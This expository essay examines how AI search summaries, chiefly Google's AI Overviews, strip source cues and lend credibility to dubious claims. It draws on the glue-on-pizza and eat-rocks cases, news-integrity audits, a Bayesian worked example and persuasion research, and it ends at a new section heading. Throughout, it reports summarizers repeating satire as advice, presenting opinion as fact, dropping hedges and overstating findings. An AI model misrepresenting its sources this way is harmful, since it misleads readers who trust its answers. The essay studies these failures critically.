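# How AI Summaries Can Launder Untrusted Sources into Trusted Advice

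## How a claim loses its source on the way into a summary

A summarizer is an AI system that reads documents and writes a single answer or summary in its own words. Chatbots that search the web, such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, do this on request. For many searches, Google automatically places an AI-written answer, called an AI Overview, above its results. In both cases, people see the answer before the documents behind it, if they see the documents at all.

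Readers may believe a claim less when they can see that it comes from a source they distrust, a reaction known as discounting. A summary can remove the signs that would have prompted this reaction. If readers then believe the claim more than they would have with its source in view, the summary has laundered it. Laundering doesn't require intent, since a summarizer can launder a joke that nobody meant to spread. Evidence on whether readers respond this way is scattered across fields as different as memory research and audits of search engines.

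### The glue answer

In May 2024 Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. Soon afterwards, people shared a screenshot of the Overview for the search "cheese not sticking to pizza". According to Landymore's *The Reason That Google's AI Suggests Using Glue on Pizza*, the first tip was to mix cheese into the sauce, and the next was to add "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to make the sauce tackier.

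Internet users found nearly the same advice in an 11-year-old Reddit comment that was almost certainly a joke. The Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* quotes more of the comment, in which the commenter promised "a little unique flavor" and preferred Elmer's school glue. Google's blog post *AI Overviews* lists the glue advice among cases where Overviews had featured "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". Google added that such errors mostly arose on uncommon queries and that many of the circulating screenshots were fake.

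| | On the Reddit page | In the wording of the Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Author | An anonymous account with an obscene name | No author, under Google's own heading |
| Age | 11 years | No date |
| Genre | A joke, with remarks on flavor and a favorite brand of glue | A household tip |
| Reception | Eight upvotes | First block on the results page |
| Rival advice | A top-ranked reply: "Too much sauce, bro" | A sensible tip in the same list |

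Every entry in the middle column is a source cue, meaning anything that helps a reader judge how far to trust a text's origin. People whose job is to sort through web pages rely on similar cues. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) mentions a document's source, its style and whether it refers to other reputable sources (the language models tested often repeated sources that they could correctly rank as bad). Overviews include links, so a reader could have recovered all of these cues by clicking through to the thread, but a reader who saw only the answer could judge it only by how odd the advice was.

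### Where the cues go

Google has published only an outline of how it produces an AI Overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes a custom version of the company's Gemini model that works alongside the ordinary ranking system and writes from the pages that search supplies. Chatbots with web search follow the same broad pattern, called retrieval-augmented generation. Outsiders can see the pages and the answer but not the steps between them, so when a cue is missing from the answer, they can usually only infer which step removed it.

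**Retrieving pages.** The system turns the question into a search and fetches pages that match. The Reddit thread matched very well because its title was "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily", but a page can match the topic well whether or not its writer was serious. Retrieval also determines which copy of a text the summarizer reads, and so which publisher's name goes with it. Another Overview from the same weeks reported that geologists recommend eating one rock a day. BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* covered that answer alongside the glue one. The advice apparently came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. According to Google, a geological software company had republished the satire on its website, and almost no serious page addressed the question. Most readers would recognize the joke under The Onion's name, but this copy appeared under the software company's, so the publisher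 cue was already misleading before any AI processed the text.

People can also separate a claim from its source, as happened with a spoof by the journalist Ben Black. He made up a figure for the number of roundabouts per square kilometre in the Welsh town of Cwmbran, then marked the story as an April Fools' joke that afternoon. By the next day a larger national news site had copied it, and the copy stayed online despite efforts to have it removed. Five years later, in the BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news*, Black described finding the claim in an AI Overview.

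Because web pages are long, a summarizer typically selects passages relevant to the question and works from those. The selection can leave out the publication's name, the date, a label such as "satire" or "opinion", a correction at the foot of the page or, on a forum, the replies. Dates are easily lost. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked how four AI assistants answered questions about the news. In an answer about bird flu, Microsoft's Copilot used a BBC article from 2006 as the source for the sentence "A vaccine trial is underway in Oxford".

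The model then combines extracts from separately named and dated pages into one continuous account. The Finnish broadcaster Yle, which took part in the EBU study, found that assistants combined articles from different dates into misleading narratives. It also found that they presented personal blogs and social media posts alongside established news organizations without indicating that their credibility differed. Merging can also hide disagreement between sources. On Reddit, the reply about too much sauce competed with the glue comment, and its higher rank showed that other users preferred it. In the Overview, the glue suggestion appeared next to a reasonable tip, and the two looked like parts of one recipe.

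**Rewriting.** The system rewrites everything in a single voice, which usually removes sarcasm and can remove attribution. Copilot's answer to a question about NATO presented as fact that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", a quote from an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra. The EBU's journalists found significant problems in separating opinion from fact in 6% of answers. The rate on the BBC's own questions had fallen from 12% to 3% in about six months, which suggests that developers can reduce this problem.

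Hedges are harder to track. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" in answers to thousands of real search queries. These words made up 2.5% of the text when GPT-4o-mini answered without searching, 1.5% when it searched the web, and 1.0% in Google's Overviews. This drop of up to 60% doesn't show that rewriting removed hedges from the cited pages, because those pages may have hedged just as little. Some caution may be lost earlier, when sources are selected, since pages with more words like "always" and "definitely" contributed more to the answers. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) provides better evidence because it compared summaries with the original texts. Summaries from many models stretched scientific findings beyond what the texts supported, though those from Anthropic's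 Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

**Adding links.** This is the only step that can restore lost cues. A link usually identifies the publisher, but it may not identify the genre. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) reports that The Verge, a technology site, found an example a few weeks after the first glue answer. A search for how much glue to add to pizza returned the same advice, now citing a Business Insider article about the fiasco. Roytburg's colleagues at Fortune could not get any Overview to appear for such searches. Business Insider was a respectable source, but its article's point was that the advice was absurd. Restoring only the publisher's name may do more harm than leaving it out, because it attaches a news organization's name to a joke. Gemini made a similar error when it credited Radio France with a claim about Elon Musk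 that came from a satirical radio segment. The answer did not identify the segment as satire, and the link led to a video from a British newspaper.

Chatbots often give no link to a source. A phrase like "experts recommend" then suggests that a source exists but gives the reader no way to judge it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 chatbot answers from two collections of real conversations. Phrases that invoke research, reports or experts appeared in 31.9% of the answers, and a written-out web address appeared in 1.33%. The real gap could be smaller, because software counted the phrases by matching word patterns and the saved conversations may lack links that users saw on screen.

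After the glue episode, Google mostly changed what goes into an Overview. It limited satire and humor, restricted user-generated content that could produce misleading advice, and improved its detection of nonsensical queries. These filters keep out some bad sources, but they don't help readers notice the ones that get through.

### Lost cues, borrowed credibility and plain error

Comparing an answer with its source page is enough to show whether the answer has lost a source cue. Borrowed credibility depends on the reader, because it is the trust that a reader has in the summarizer and extends to a claim it merely repeats. Either can occur without the other. An Overview might state plainly that a tip comes from an anonymous forum comment, and a reader might still take the tip's place at the top of Google's page as an endorsement. If a summary leaves out that a report came from a good newspaper,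 a reader who distrusts chatbots might believe the report less.

A summary can also introduce an error by making a claim that is not in its source. In one Gemini answer, American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "certain goods, including fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited described the tariffs as punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. The error arose in the summary, not from a dubious publisher. Xu and colleagues split Overviews from spring 2026 into 98,020 single claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them, though part of that figure reflects pages whose text their software could not fully retrieve. They also found little relation between a page's credibility and how faithfully the Overview reported it. Better sources would therefore not prevent misreporting, and the glue answer was wrong even though it reported its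 source faithfully.

The BBC and EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which catalogues the ways assistants fail, also separates these problems. It lists fabricated facts under accuracy and has separate entries for unlabelled opinion, missing viewpoints, out-of-date sources and over-confident tone. Dropped hedges don't fit neatly into one category. "Garlic may lower blood pressure" and "garlic lowers blood pressure" are different claims, so a summary that drops the "may" both misreports its source and removes a cue that the claim is uncertain.

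Laundering is a difference in belief, which an experiment can measure. One group of readers sees the original with its source in view, a comparable group sees the summary, and both estimate how likely the claim is to be true. Then:

laundering = average belief after the summary − average belief after the original with its source in view

A result of zero or below means no laundering on average, as one would expect if people trusted AI answers no more than they trusted the source. To help explain a positive result, a third group can read the exact words of the summary with no source and no sign that an AI wrote them. If this group believes the claim more than readers of the original do, the missing cues and any change of tone account for that part of the gap. Any further belief that the AI label adds is borrowed credibility. The claim has to stay the same throughout, or the measurement will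 include the effects of plain error.

The definition covers true claims as well as false ones. Readers can come to believe a true claim from a disreputable website in the same way, and they would be better informed as a result.

### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Under Bayes' rule, the reader updates on a piece of evidence by multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

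The reader comes across a forum post that makes the claim. Forums contain plenty of nonsense, so such a post is only 1.25 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds that the claim is true rise to 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.3125, a probability of about 24%.

Now suppose the reader saw the claim in an AI summary instead, and treated the summary as evidence nine times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds become 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, a probability of about 69%. Because the summary only repeats the post, laundering accounts for about 45 percentage points of that probability.

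A ratio of nine would be reasonable for a summarizer that checked what it repeated. If the claim can reach the summary only through the post, the correct ratio for the summary is the post's 1.25 multiplied by how many times more likely the summarizer is to repeat the post when the claim is true than when it is false. For a summarizer that copies regardless of truth, that multiplier is 1, so the summary supports the claim exactly as much as the post does. The multiplier would have to be 7.2 to justify the reader's ratio of nine.

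The third group in the experiment sees the same words with no source and no AI label. If a reader thought those words were twice as likely to appear if the claim was true as if it was false, belief would reach 33%. Lost cues would then explain about 10 of the 45 points, and borrowed credibility about 36 (the two don't add up to exactly 45 because of rounding).

The effect depends heavily on what the reader already believes. A reader who gives glue on pizza a 1% chance of being good advice, and who trusts the Overview as much as the reader above, ends up at only about 8%. That may be why the public mostly mocked the glue answer. Nobody measured whether people believed it, so the case demonstrates the loss of cues but doesn't establish whether laundering occurred. The effect would be larger for claims that a reader has no particular reason to find absurd.

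## Four views of what AI summaries do to dubious claims

Critics of AI search took the glue answer as proof that readers should not have to get their sources through a machine. Google treated it as a rare failure of a filter that mostly works, and noted that users are quick to point out such mistakes. These reactions reflect four views: that summaries launder dubious claims, that summaries filter them out, that readers discount AI answers anyway, and that links and warnings let readers check for themselves. Google has defended the last three.

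### Summaries launder

Chirag Shah, an information scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, both at the University of Washington, made this case before ChatGPT existed. Google researchers had proposed that search engines answer questions as a domain expert would, and the company had demonstrated LaMDA, a conversational language model. Shah and Bender (2022) replied in *Situating Search* that an answer sounds more final than a list of links. Blending several sources into one text also hides how many there were and how they differ.

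One of their examples is a tenant who searches for "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The matching pages come from local governments, charities and predatory organizations. A list of results shows the tenant those names, so the tenant can start to work out which are which. A written answer could draw on any mixture of them.

Another example is a patient looking for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse. Hospitals tell "you" on their websites to call at any time, but "you" means their own patients or members of a particular insurance plan. In a list of search results, the web address at least shows whose nurse it is. A summary that leaves out the source changes the advice even if it copies every word, because readers need the source to know who "you" refers to.

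Emily Bender's *Information is Relational* (2024) applies the argument to AI Overviews. Bender imagines a reader whose medical search returns the Mayo Clinic, the commercial site WebMD, the television doctor Dr. Oz and a patients' forum. This reader knows the Mayo Clinic as a renowned treatment center and Dr. Oz as a charlatan, and would want to confirm anything on the forum before acting on it. Even an answer that combined all four without mistakes would leave the reader no way to apply that knowledge.

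Bender, following the scholar Safiya Noble, adds that the words gain a new context, because they now come from an automated system that many people see as objective, run by a company whose stated mission is to organize the world's information. One Overview cited a study by state geologists for the claim that most people would live their whole lives without an eruption of Mount Rainier, "with the possible exception of the very end". The line came from The Needling, a local satirical paper. The loss of the old context corresponds to lost source cues, and the new context to borrowed credibility.

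In *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, Bailey (2025) argues that AI summaries gain credibility for reasons unrelated to where their claims came from. People take fluent prose as a sign of truth, and they read it inside search engines, email programs and document editors that they already trust. She expects the problem to grow because people who rely on quick, authoritative-seeming answers gradually become less willing to question them.

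In *Invisible prescribers*, van Kolfschooten and Gross worry that AI summaries present good and bad medical advice together. When they asked Google whether coconut oil can clean teeth, the AI Overview gave instructions for "oil pulling", which they say dental science does not support, alongside legitimate advice on oral hygiene. The sound advice makes the rest seem more credible. Ordinary search results also varied in quality, but patients could compare them and bring questions to a doctor.

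All of this compares the summary with a reader who would have looked at the sources and judged them reasonably well. Shah and Bender don't claim that ordinary search guarantees this, and they complain that people who spread misinformation can already push their pages up the rankings until they appear beside credible ones. In *Are We Ok With "Overviews" For Our Information Needs?*, Shah grants that people often trust Google's results blindly. He argues that someone who came across the glue comment among other search results would have applied common sense, while the AI system passed it on without the surrounding results that might have exposed it. But people can apply common sense to an Overview too, as those who mocked the glue answer did.

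### Summaries filter

According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), the system does much of the sorting that critics want readers to do. Google says its ranking systems, refined over more than 20 years, pick out relevant and reliable pages. It designed Overviews to show only information that high-quality results support, and it uses spam filters to keep out low-quality pages. It sets a higher bar for "Your Money or Your Life" queries, where bad information could do serious harm. For questions that the web barely covers, such as how many rocks to eat, it tries not to show an Overview.

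AI Mode, a more conversational form of Google search, splits a question into subtopics and runs many searches at once, so it can consult more pages than most people would open. Google also says it trained the model by rewarding statements that are likely to be accurate and are supported by the material the model reads.

A hurried person may open the first result and stop there, so Google's filter only has to screen claims better than that person does to be an improvement. If the filter works, the summarizer repeats true claims more readily than false ones, unlike the indiscriminate copier in the earlier worked example. Readers should then believe a claim somewhat more because the summarizer repeated it. An experiment might still find laundering, but some of the extra belief would be justified.

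How much trust a summary deserves depends on how much agreement among pages counts as evidence. Ten pages that copied the same April Fools' story would agree, but they would amount to one source. Google warns that if most of the web takes one side on a topic, answers in AI Mode may do the same. Van Kolfschooten and Gross argue that a summarizer amplifies the most visible information, which may not be the most reliable. They also say that Google's extra scrutiny of health searches does not appear to extend to Overviews, but Google's document says it does.

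The two camps judge the same record differently. After the glue episode, Google reassured users that its tests had found Overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts it already displayed in search results. That comparison does not reassure critics. Shah and Bender's *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024) uses such extracts as examples of harm. In one from 2021, Google took a university's list of things not to do when someone has had a seizure and left out the words "Do not", so the list read as instructions.

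Emily Bender (2024) gives a more general reply in *Information literacy and chatbots as search*. She argues that a system that is right 95% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people trust it more and are less able to catch the remaining errors. In 100 answers, the better system makes 5 errors and the worse one makes 50. Even if readers caught none of the 5, they would have to catch more than 45 of the 50 for the worse system to mislead them less often. They might do so if the system were so poor that they checked everything it produced, but that is a lot to expect. The argument is stronger if the rare errors are also the most harmful ones.

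### Readers protect themselves

People who expect AI answers to contain mistakes may believe a claim less when it is labeled as coming from an AI. If they discount it at least as much as they would have discounted the original source, the summary makes the claim no more believable than the source would have, and possibly less.

Google hinted at this view when it responded to the glue episode by saying that users have "never been shy about pointing out oddities or errors". It later relied on the view in Munich, where two publishers had sued because Overviews wrongly linked them to fraudulent schemes. PC Gamer reported that Google argued most users know not to trust AI-generated information blindly and can check the linked sources. The court rejected this defense, and Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Even Bender, who has warned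 about AI search, gave the view some support when she said she thought most people who saw her warnings were already suitably skeptical, though her followers are hardly typical users.

Users can publicly point out only the errors they spot. A plausible mistake on an unfamiliar subject may mislead thousands of people without anyone mocking it online, so the reaction to the glue answer is weak evidence of how readers handle ordinary errors. Readers also can't discount an answer for being AI-written if they don't know that it is, and Xu and colleagues suggest that many people who see Overviews may not realize this. People may also say they distrust AI summaries while still absorbing their claims. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares how helpful shoppers say a summary was with how far it shifted their opinion of a product.

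A reader who distrusts every AI answer equally will also give too little credit to advice that came from a good hospital. This distrust protects the reader from laundering but doesn't help them tell the hospital's advice from the forum's.

### Disclosure is enough

The fourth view is that a summarizer has done its job if it shows its sources and warns users that it can be wrong. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, states that Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and tells users to check important information in more than one place, open the supporting links and try several versions of a question. Users can't turn Overviews off, but after searching they can select a "Web" filter that shows only links.

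One advantage of this approach is that nobody has to decide for readers which publishers to believe. Checking takes effort, and readers are well placed to judge which answers are worth checking. To take two queries that Shah and Bender discuss, a person who asks for the height of Mount Fuji can probably accept the first answer, but a person who takes the painkiller OxyContin and asks how many drinks are safe should not. Readers can also still find every cue by following the link, as they could with the glue answer.

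Some critics of AI search want disclosure too. Bailey asks for citations by default, with each claim clearly linked to its evidence, but considers this only a start. She also wants companies to face consequences for confident errors, and summarizers to slow readers down slightly, for instance with a short prompt that presents another view or points out uncertainty. She makes an exception for matters of consensus such as vaccine safety, where she prefers authoritative guidance. Shah and Bender accept that showing the source documents reduces the risk somewhat, and they too defend a little "friction", meaning effort that gives people a chance to question what they find.

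Bender objects that a summary discourages people from opening the links beneath it. If so, most readers never see the sources, even though they are linked. The warning on the help page applies equally to every Overview, so it doesn't help readers decide which ones to doubt.

### Which views can be true together

Summaries can filter out some dubious claims and launder the rest, so that fewer reach the reader but the reader believes each one more strongly. Suppose that without summaries a reader would come across 20 false claims on forums and give each a 24% chance of being true, as with the forum post in the earlier example. Those probabilities add up to 4.8, a rough measure of the reader's total false belief. If summaries raise belief in each claim to 69% but let only 5 of the 20 through, the total falls to about 3.5, and the reader is better off despite the laundering. If they let 10 through,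 the total rises to 6.9. With these invented numbers, summaries have to filter out about two-thirds of the false claims for the reader to break even. This calculation ignores true claims, which summaries can also filter out or make more believable.

Google's three positions are consistent, but each makes the others less necessary. The better the filter works, the less reason readers have to doubt the answers, and readers who already doubt them have less need of a warning. There is also some tension between Google's post about the glue episode, which said that people trust Google Search to provide accurate information, and its position in Munich, which relied on their caution about AI. People can trust a service without trusting it blindly, but the balance between trust and caution matters a great deal here.

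The laundering view and the view that readers protect themselves conflict most sharply, over whether a reader believes a claim more when it appears in a summary than in its source. Both could be right about different claims. Readers may reject absurd advice wherever they find it, but accept a plausible dosage or statistic in a summary that they would have doubted on a forum.

Part of Shah and Bender's case applies even if an AI summary is correct and readers believe it exactly as much as the evidence warrants. People who always receive a finished answer get less practice at judging which websites to trust. A patient may also never discover the forum where other people with the same illness share their experience.

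### The questions of fact that divide them

Most of the remaining disagreement comes down to six questions that researchers can test.

1. Do readers use source cues? If people judge a claim mainly by whether it sounds plausible or fits what they already think, removing its source takes little away. Summaries could then launder only through borrowed credibility or a more confident tone.

2. Do readers remember source cues? Someone may doubt a claim on Monday because of where it appeared, then recall the claim on Friday and forget the source. In that case the original page protects readers only for a while, and a test done immediately after reading would exaggerate the lasting difference between page and summary.

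3. Which sources get into AI answers? The filtering view requires them to be better than the pages that readers would otherwise have used, which is a harder test than being better than the average web page.

4. How do language models weigh the sources they retrieve? A search may return both a hospital and a spam site. If the model prefers whichever page matches the question more closely, good ranking has achieved only part of what Google promises.

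5. Do AI answers change what people believe, and do they change it more than the same claim would at its source? Surveys of trust in AI can't settle this, because people may be poor judges of what influences them.

6. Do citations or other provenance displays restore the discount? Readers would have to notice the display, and it would have to tell them something about quality. A publisher's name means little to a person who has never heard of the publisher. Shah and Bender called for user studies of when people click through to check an answer, and the case for disclosure depends heavily on what such studies find.

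## Whether readers discount claims from sources they distrust

Hiding a source in a summary makes little difference to readers who would have ignored the source anyway. *A Survey on the Criteria Used to Judge (Fake) News* (2025) found that 61% of Italian respondents said they considered the reliability of the source when deciding that a news item was true, while 65% said they considered whether its content was consistent. Experiments that change only the source are a better test than self-reports, and their results are mixed.

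### Two routes to persuasion

Psychologists distinguish two ways a message can change someone's mind. People can think through the arguments and compare them with what they know (the systematic route), or they can apply a rule of thumb, such as "experts can be trusted", and mostly skip the arguments (the heuristic route). Chaiken (1980), who developed this distinction, described an older view of the audience as a "lazy organism" that accepts or rejects a message because of its source, "without really absorbing the arguments used". Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model makes a similar distinction between central and peripheral routes.

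Suppose an article claims that a supplement prevents migraines. A reader with some time and medical knowledge might check how many patients took part in the trial and whether it had a control group. A reader with neither can still notice that the article comes from a company that sells the supplement. Both theories predict that source cues matter most to people who are unable or unmotivated to examine the message. Most people combine the routes and put in about as much effort as they need to feel confident.

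Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010) argued in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* that people who already have an opinion on a subject usually treat it as better evidence than a stranger's credentials. If so, the source should matter most to people who have no opinion yet and can't easily form one from the message.

### What persuasion experiments found

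Kumkale and colleagues combined 53 sets of results, covering 4,502 people. In each experiment, some participants received a persuasive message from a credible source and others received it from a source that lacked credibility. Right after the message, the credible source had persuaded people more by an average of 0.35 standard deviations (0.42 under a statistical model that lets the true effect vary between experiments). If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.35 means that the average person who heard from the credible source agreed with the message more than about 64% of those who heard it from the other source did.

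The average conceals large differences between audiences:

| Effect of source credibility, in standard deviations | Little or moderate knowledge of the subject | High knowledge of the subject |
|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Prior attitude | 0.33 | 0.24 |

For people with no opinion and little knowledge, the effect was about twice the overall average. It was also larger when people without a prior attitude received the message once (0.78) rather than repeatedly (0.53), presumably because repetition gave them more chance to take in the arguments. Few people know so little about whether glue belongs on pizza, but people often turn to a search engine because they know little about a subject, and they probably read the answer once. Many of them would therefore be among the readers for whom sources matter most.

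The effect could depend heavily on the topic, even within one experiment. In a 1951 study by Hovland and Weiss, included in the meta-analysis, a credible source made a large difference to opinions about atomic submarines (0.83) and almost none to opinions about the future of movie theaters (0.03). Each comparison involved only about 60 people, so chance may account for some of the gap.

The evidence supported the theories less well on motivation. They predict that people rely less on the source when a topic affects them personally, but the source's immediate effect was about the same for topics of high and low relevance. However, only two sets of results for people with no prior attitude involved a highly relevant topic, too few to settle the question.

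These figures come from experiments in which participants noticed the source and recognized it as good or bad. Kumkale and colleagues excluded experiments in which participants rated the supposedly poor source as highly as the good one. On the web, a reader may overlook the publisher's name or not know whether to trust it, so the average effect there could be smaller. The effect also shrinks over the following weeks, for reasons related to memory.

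### Why a publisher's name often changes nothing

The effect was much weaker for news headlines. Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, showed 562 Americans 24 actual headlines, half true and half false, formatted as Facebook posts. One group saw no publisher, another saw the web domain in small grey text, and a third also saw a banner with the publisher's logo. All three groups were about equally good at telling true headlines from false ones. The banner again made no difference in a repeat with 1,845 people. It had no effect even on a headline from Fox News, which Donald Trump's supporters strongly trusted and Hillary Clinton's supporters strongly distrusted.

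Dias and colleagues propose that readers could already infer from the headline most of what the publisher's name would tell them. Headlines from distrusted sites tend to sound wrong even when no source is shown. The correlation between how accurate people found the headlines without a source and how much a separate group trusted the publishers was 0.73. In two larger surveys, which used 600 headlines from 60 websites, it was 0.53 and 0.43.

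Under Bayes' rule, a reader shouldn't count the same evidence twice. An absurd headline already lowers the odds that a story is true. Learning that it came from a fake-news site should lower them further only if that site's absurd headlines are false more often than absurd headlines elsewhere. Content alone can reveal a lot about whether a story is true. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined experiments with 194,438 participants from 40 countries and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. They erred toward doubting true stories rather than believing false ones.

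If readers already judge a headline by how plausible it sounds, the publisher's name should matter only when it conflicts with that judgment. Dias and colleagues tested this by having 2,007 people rate 30 headlines, either with no source or with the publisher's domain in bold. Naming a trusted publisher raised belief in headlines that sounded implausible. Naming a distrusted publisher lowered belief in plausible headlines but had little effect on implausible ones. This second result is the most direct evidence that leaving out a distrusted source can make a claim more believable, and it applies to the claims that would most worry critics of AI summaries, plausible ones from sites that readers would have distrusted.

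Many such claims turned out to be true. Of 400 headlines from fake-news and hyperpartisan sites, participants found 120 plausible. Fact-checking confirmed 65 of these as entirely true, found some falsehood in 34, and found no evidence either way for the other 21. Hiding the publisher would therefore have raised belief in almost two true headlines for every false one. The discount is still reasonable, since a reader who would otherwise accept nearly all 120 has good reason to be more doubtful. But applying the same discount to all of them doesn't help the reader tell which are true. The headlines were among these sites' most popular from 2017 and 2018, and the balance could be quite different for other material, such as medical advice on a forum.

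### A bad name compared with no name

Most persuasion research compares a good source with a bad one. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a made-up article about superfoods changed readers' attitudes more when it seemed to come from the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung than from the less credible Bild. A summary that drops a bad source leaves the reader with no source rather than a good one, so the difference in persuasion may be smaller.

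*Source memory for advertisements* reports a direct test using product claims. People found the claims more credible when they came from a trustworthy testing source, but they rated claims labeled as advertising about the same as claims with no stated source.

Readers apparently treat an anonymous product claim with some suspicion. In the earlier worked example, missing cues added about 10 percentage points of belief, but their true contribution may often be smaller if readers are as suspicious of other anonymous claims. Laundering would then depend more on credibility borrowed from the assistant, whose name replaces the original source's. The higher ratings for the testing source also suggest that readers may believe a sound claim somewhat less when a summary omits its reputable source.

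This result is compatible with Dias and colleagues' finding that people gave plausible headlines lower ratings when they came from distrusted sites, because an average across all kinds of claims can hide an effect on the plausible ones. The degree of distrust may also matter. People are used to advertising, whereas the reader in Emily Bender's medical example considers Dr. Oz a charlatan. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026) describes low credibility as a possible forewarning that leads people to guard their beliefs before they take in the message. The name of a known charlatan may put readers on guard more effectively than the word "advertisement".

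### Ratings for unfamiliar sources

Since readers know few websites well, an expert rating might tell them more than a website's name does. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested this outside the laboratory in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*. In May and June 2020, they randomly encouraged some participants in a survey of American adults to install NewsGuard, a browser extension that places colored shields beside links in search results and social media feeds. Green shields mark reliable sites, red shields mark unreliable ones, gray shields mark user-generated content such as Reddit, and gold shields mark satire such as The Onion. The gray and gold shields would have given readers the genre cues missing from the glue and rocks answers.

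After about three weeks, 3,337 people completed a second survey, and 968 participants also shared their browsing records. Those who had the shields read no less news from unreliable sites than those without them, and were no less likely to believe six false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The study was large enough to rule out even small average effects.

The null result is weaker evidence about discounting than it seems. More than 65% of the people whose browsing Aslett and colleagues tracked had visited no unreliable news site in the weeks before the trial, and the typical person spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages, so the red shields had few chances to work. The survey also asked about widely circulated claims, whether or not participants had seen them beside a shield. It therefore measured whether the labels improved people's beliefs in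 general, which is much harder than making someone doubt the page in front of them. Among the tenth of participants with the least reliable news diets, the average reliability score of what they read rose by 5.4% during the trial and 8.6% in the two weeks after it. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance and treat it as suggestive.

Credibility ratings changed people's beliefs in a simulated social network. Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment*, gave 415 Americans 80 posts to like, share, flag or skip. Each post came from a different invented account and made a true or false claim, such as the true one that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. Some participants saw a colored badge on every account, with a credibility score from 0 to 100. They came to believe false claims less and true claims more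 than participants who saw no badges. The effects were modest, with the badges accounting for roughly 3% of the variation in belief in false claims and 5% for true ones.

Readers may have used the scores to discount posts from low-scoring accounts, but the design leaves other explanations open. Comments beneath every post correctly confirmed or refuted the claim. Participants also had their own credibility scores, which tended to fall when they liked or shared something false, so they had a reason to read those comments carefully. The accounts' scores were a poor guide by comparison, averaging 42 for false posts and 55 for true ones, with a wide spread around both. Prike and colleagues think the link between an account's score and the truth of its posts was too weak to explain the whole result, and suggest that the badges made people think harder about whether each post was true. They also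 mention two earlier experiments that showed numerical source ratings with news articles, only one of which found an effect on belief.

Labels that give the genre of a story have done no better than publishers' names. *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility* (Peacock, Masullo and Stroud, 2022) reports two online experiments in which readers paid little attention to such labels and judged the stories equally credible with or without them. A label that explained the type of story was easier to remember. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) note in *Judging a text by its author* that people often need explicit instruction before they can evaluate a source well.

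### When a claim has more than one source

Online, a claim often reaches a reader through several parties. For example, a newspaper publishes a story, a portal republishes it, and a friend shares the portal's link. Researchers call the party that delivers the story the proximate source and those further back distal sources. In an experiment with 231 people, reported in *Source cues in online news*, Kang, Bae and colleagues (2011) separately varied the credibility of the proximate and distal sources, along with how involved readers were in the topic. Highly involved readers took both sources into account, while less involved readers relied mainly on the proximate one.

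The two routes would predict this result, because the nearest name takes the least effort to find. An AI assistant is now the proximate source for many claims, and arguably a more dominant one than a portal, since it rewrites the story in its own words instead of displaying someone else's. If the result carries over to assistants, casual users would judge an answer largely by what they think of the assistant, even when the answer names its original source. Any laundering would then come mostly from credibility borrowed from the assistant.

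Involved readers lose more when a summary omits a source. A patient asking about her own medication would probably have weighed the forum as well as the search engine that led her there, but she can't do that if the summary never mentions the forum. However, the experiment is 15 years old and its participants could see both sources, so it can't show whether involved readers who see only an assistant's answer will look for the missing source.

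### Cues that mislead

Source cues can also make readers' judgments worse. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy. One argued that because fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, people should keep to the tradition. Depending on their group, participants read that the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or they read nothing about the author. People had written all the comments with AI assistance.

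Participants rated the fallacious comments 2.40 on average when they had no label, 2.53 when the label named an AI, and 3.35 when it named a human. "Human with AI assistance" had almost the same effect as "human". Participants rated sound comments about 3.8 under every label, so the human label removed roughly two-thirds of the gap in ratings between sound and fallacious comments. Participants who saw either of the two more trusted labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which Nahar and colleagues interpret as a sign that they relied on the label and examined the arguments less.

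As with advertising, the less trusted label left ratings close to those with no label, and the trusted label raised them. But this time the increase was a mistake, because who wrote a comment has no bearing on whether its argument is valid. A summary that omitted the word "human" would have helped these readers, unless it substituted another name they found just as reassuring. The effect may differ in ordinary reading, where people haven't just been introduced to logical fallacies and far fewer than half of the comments may contain one.

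## What readers remember about where a claim came from

A source cue protects readers only while they connect the claim with its source, and people often remember sources poorly.

### How people work out where a memory came from

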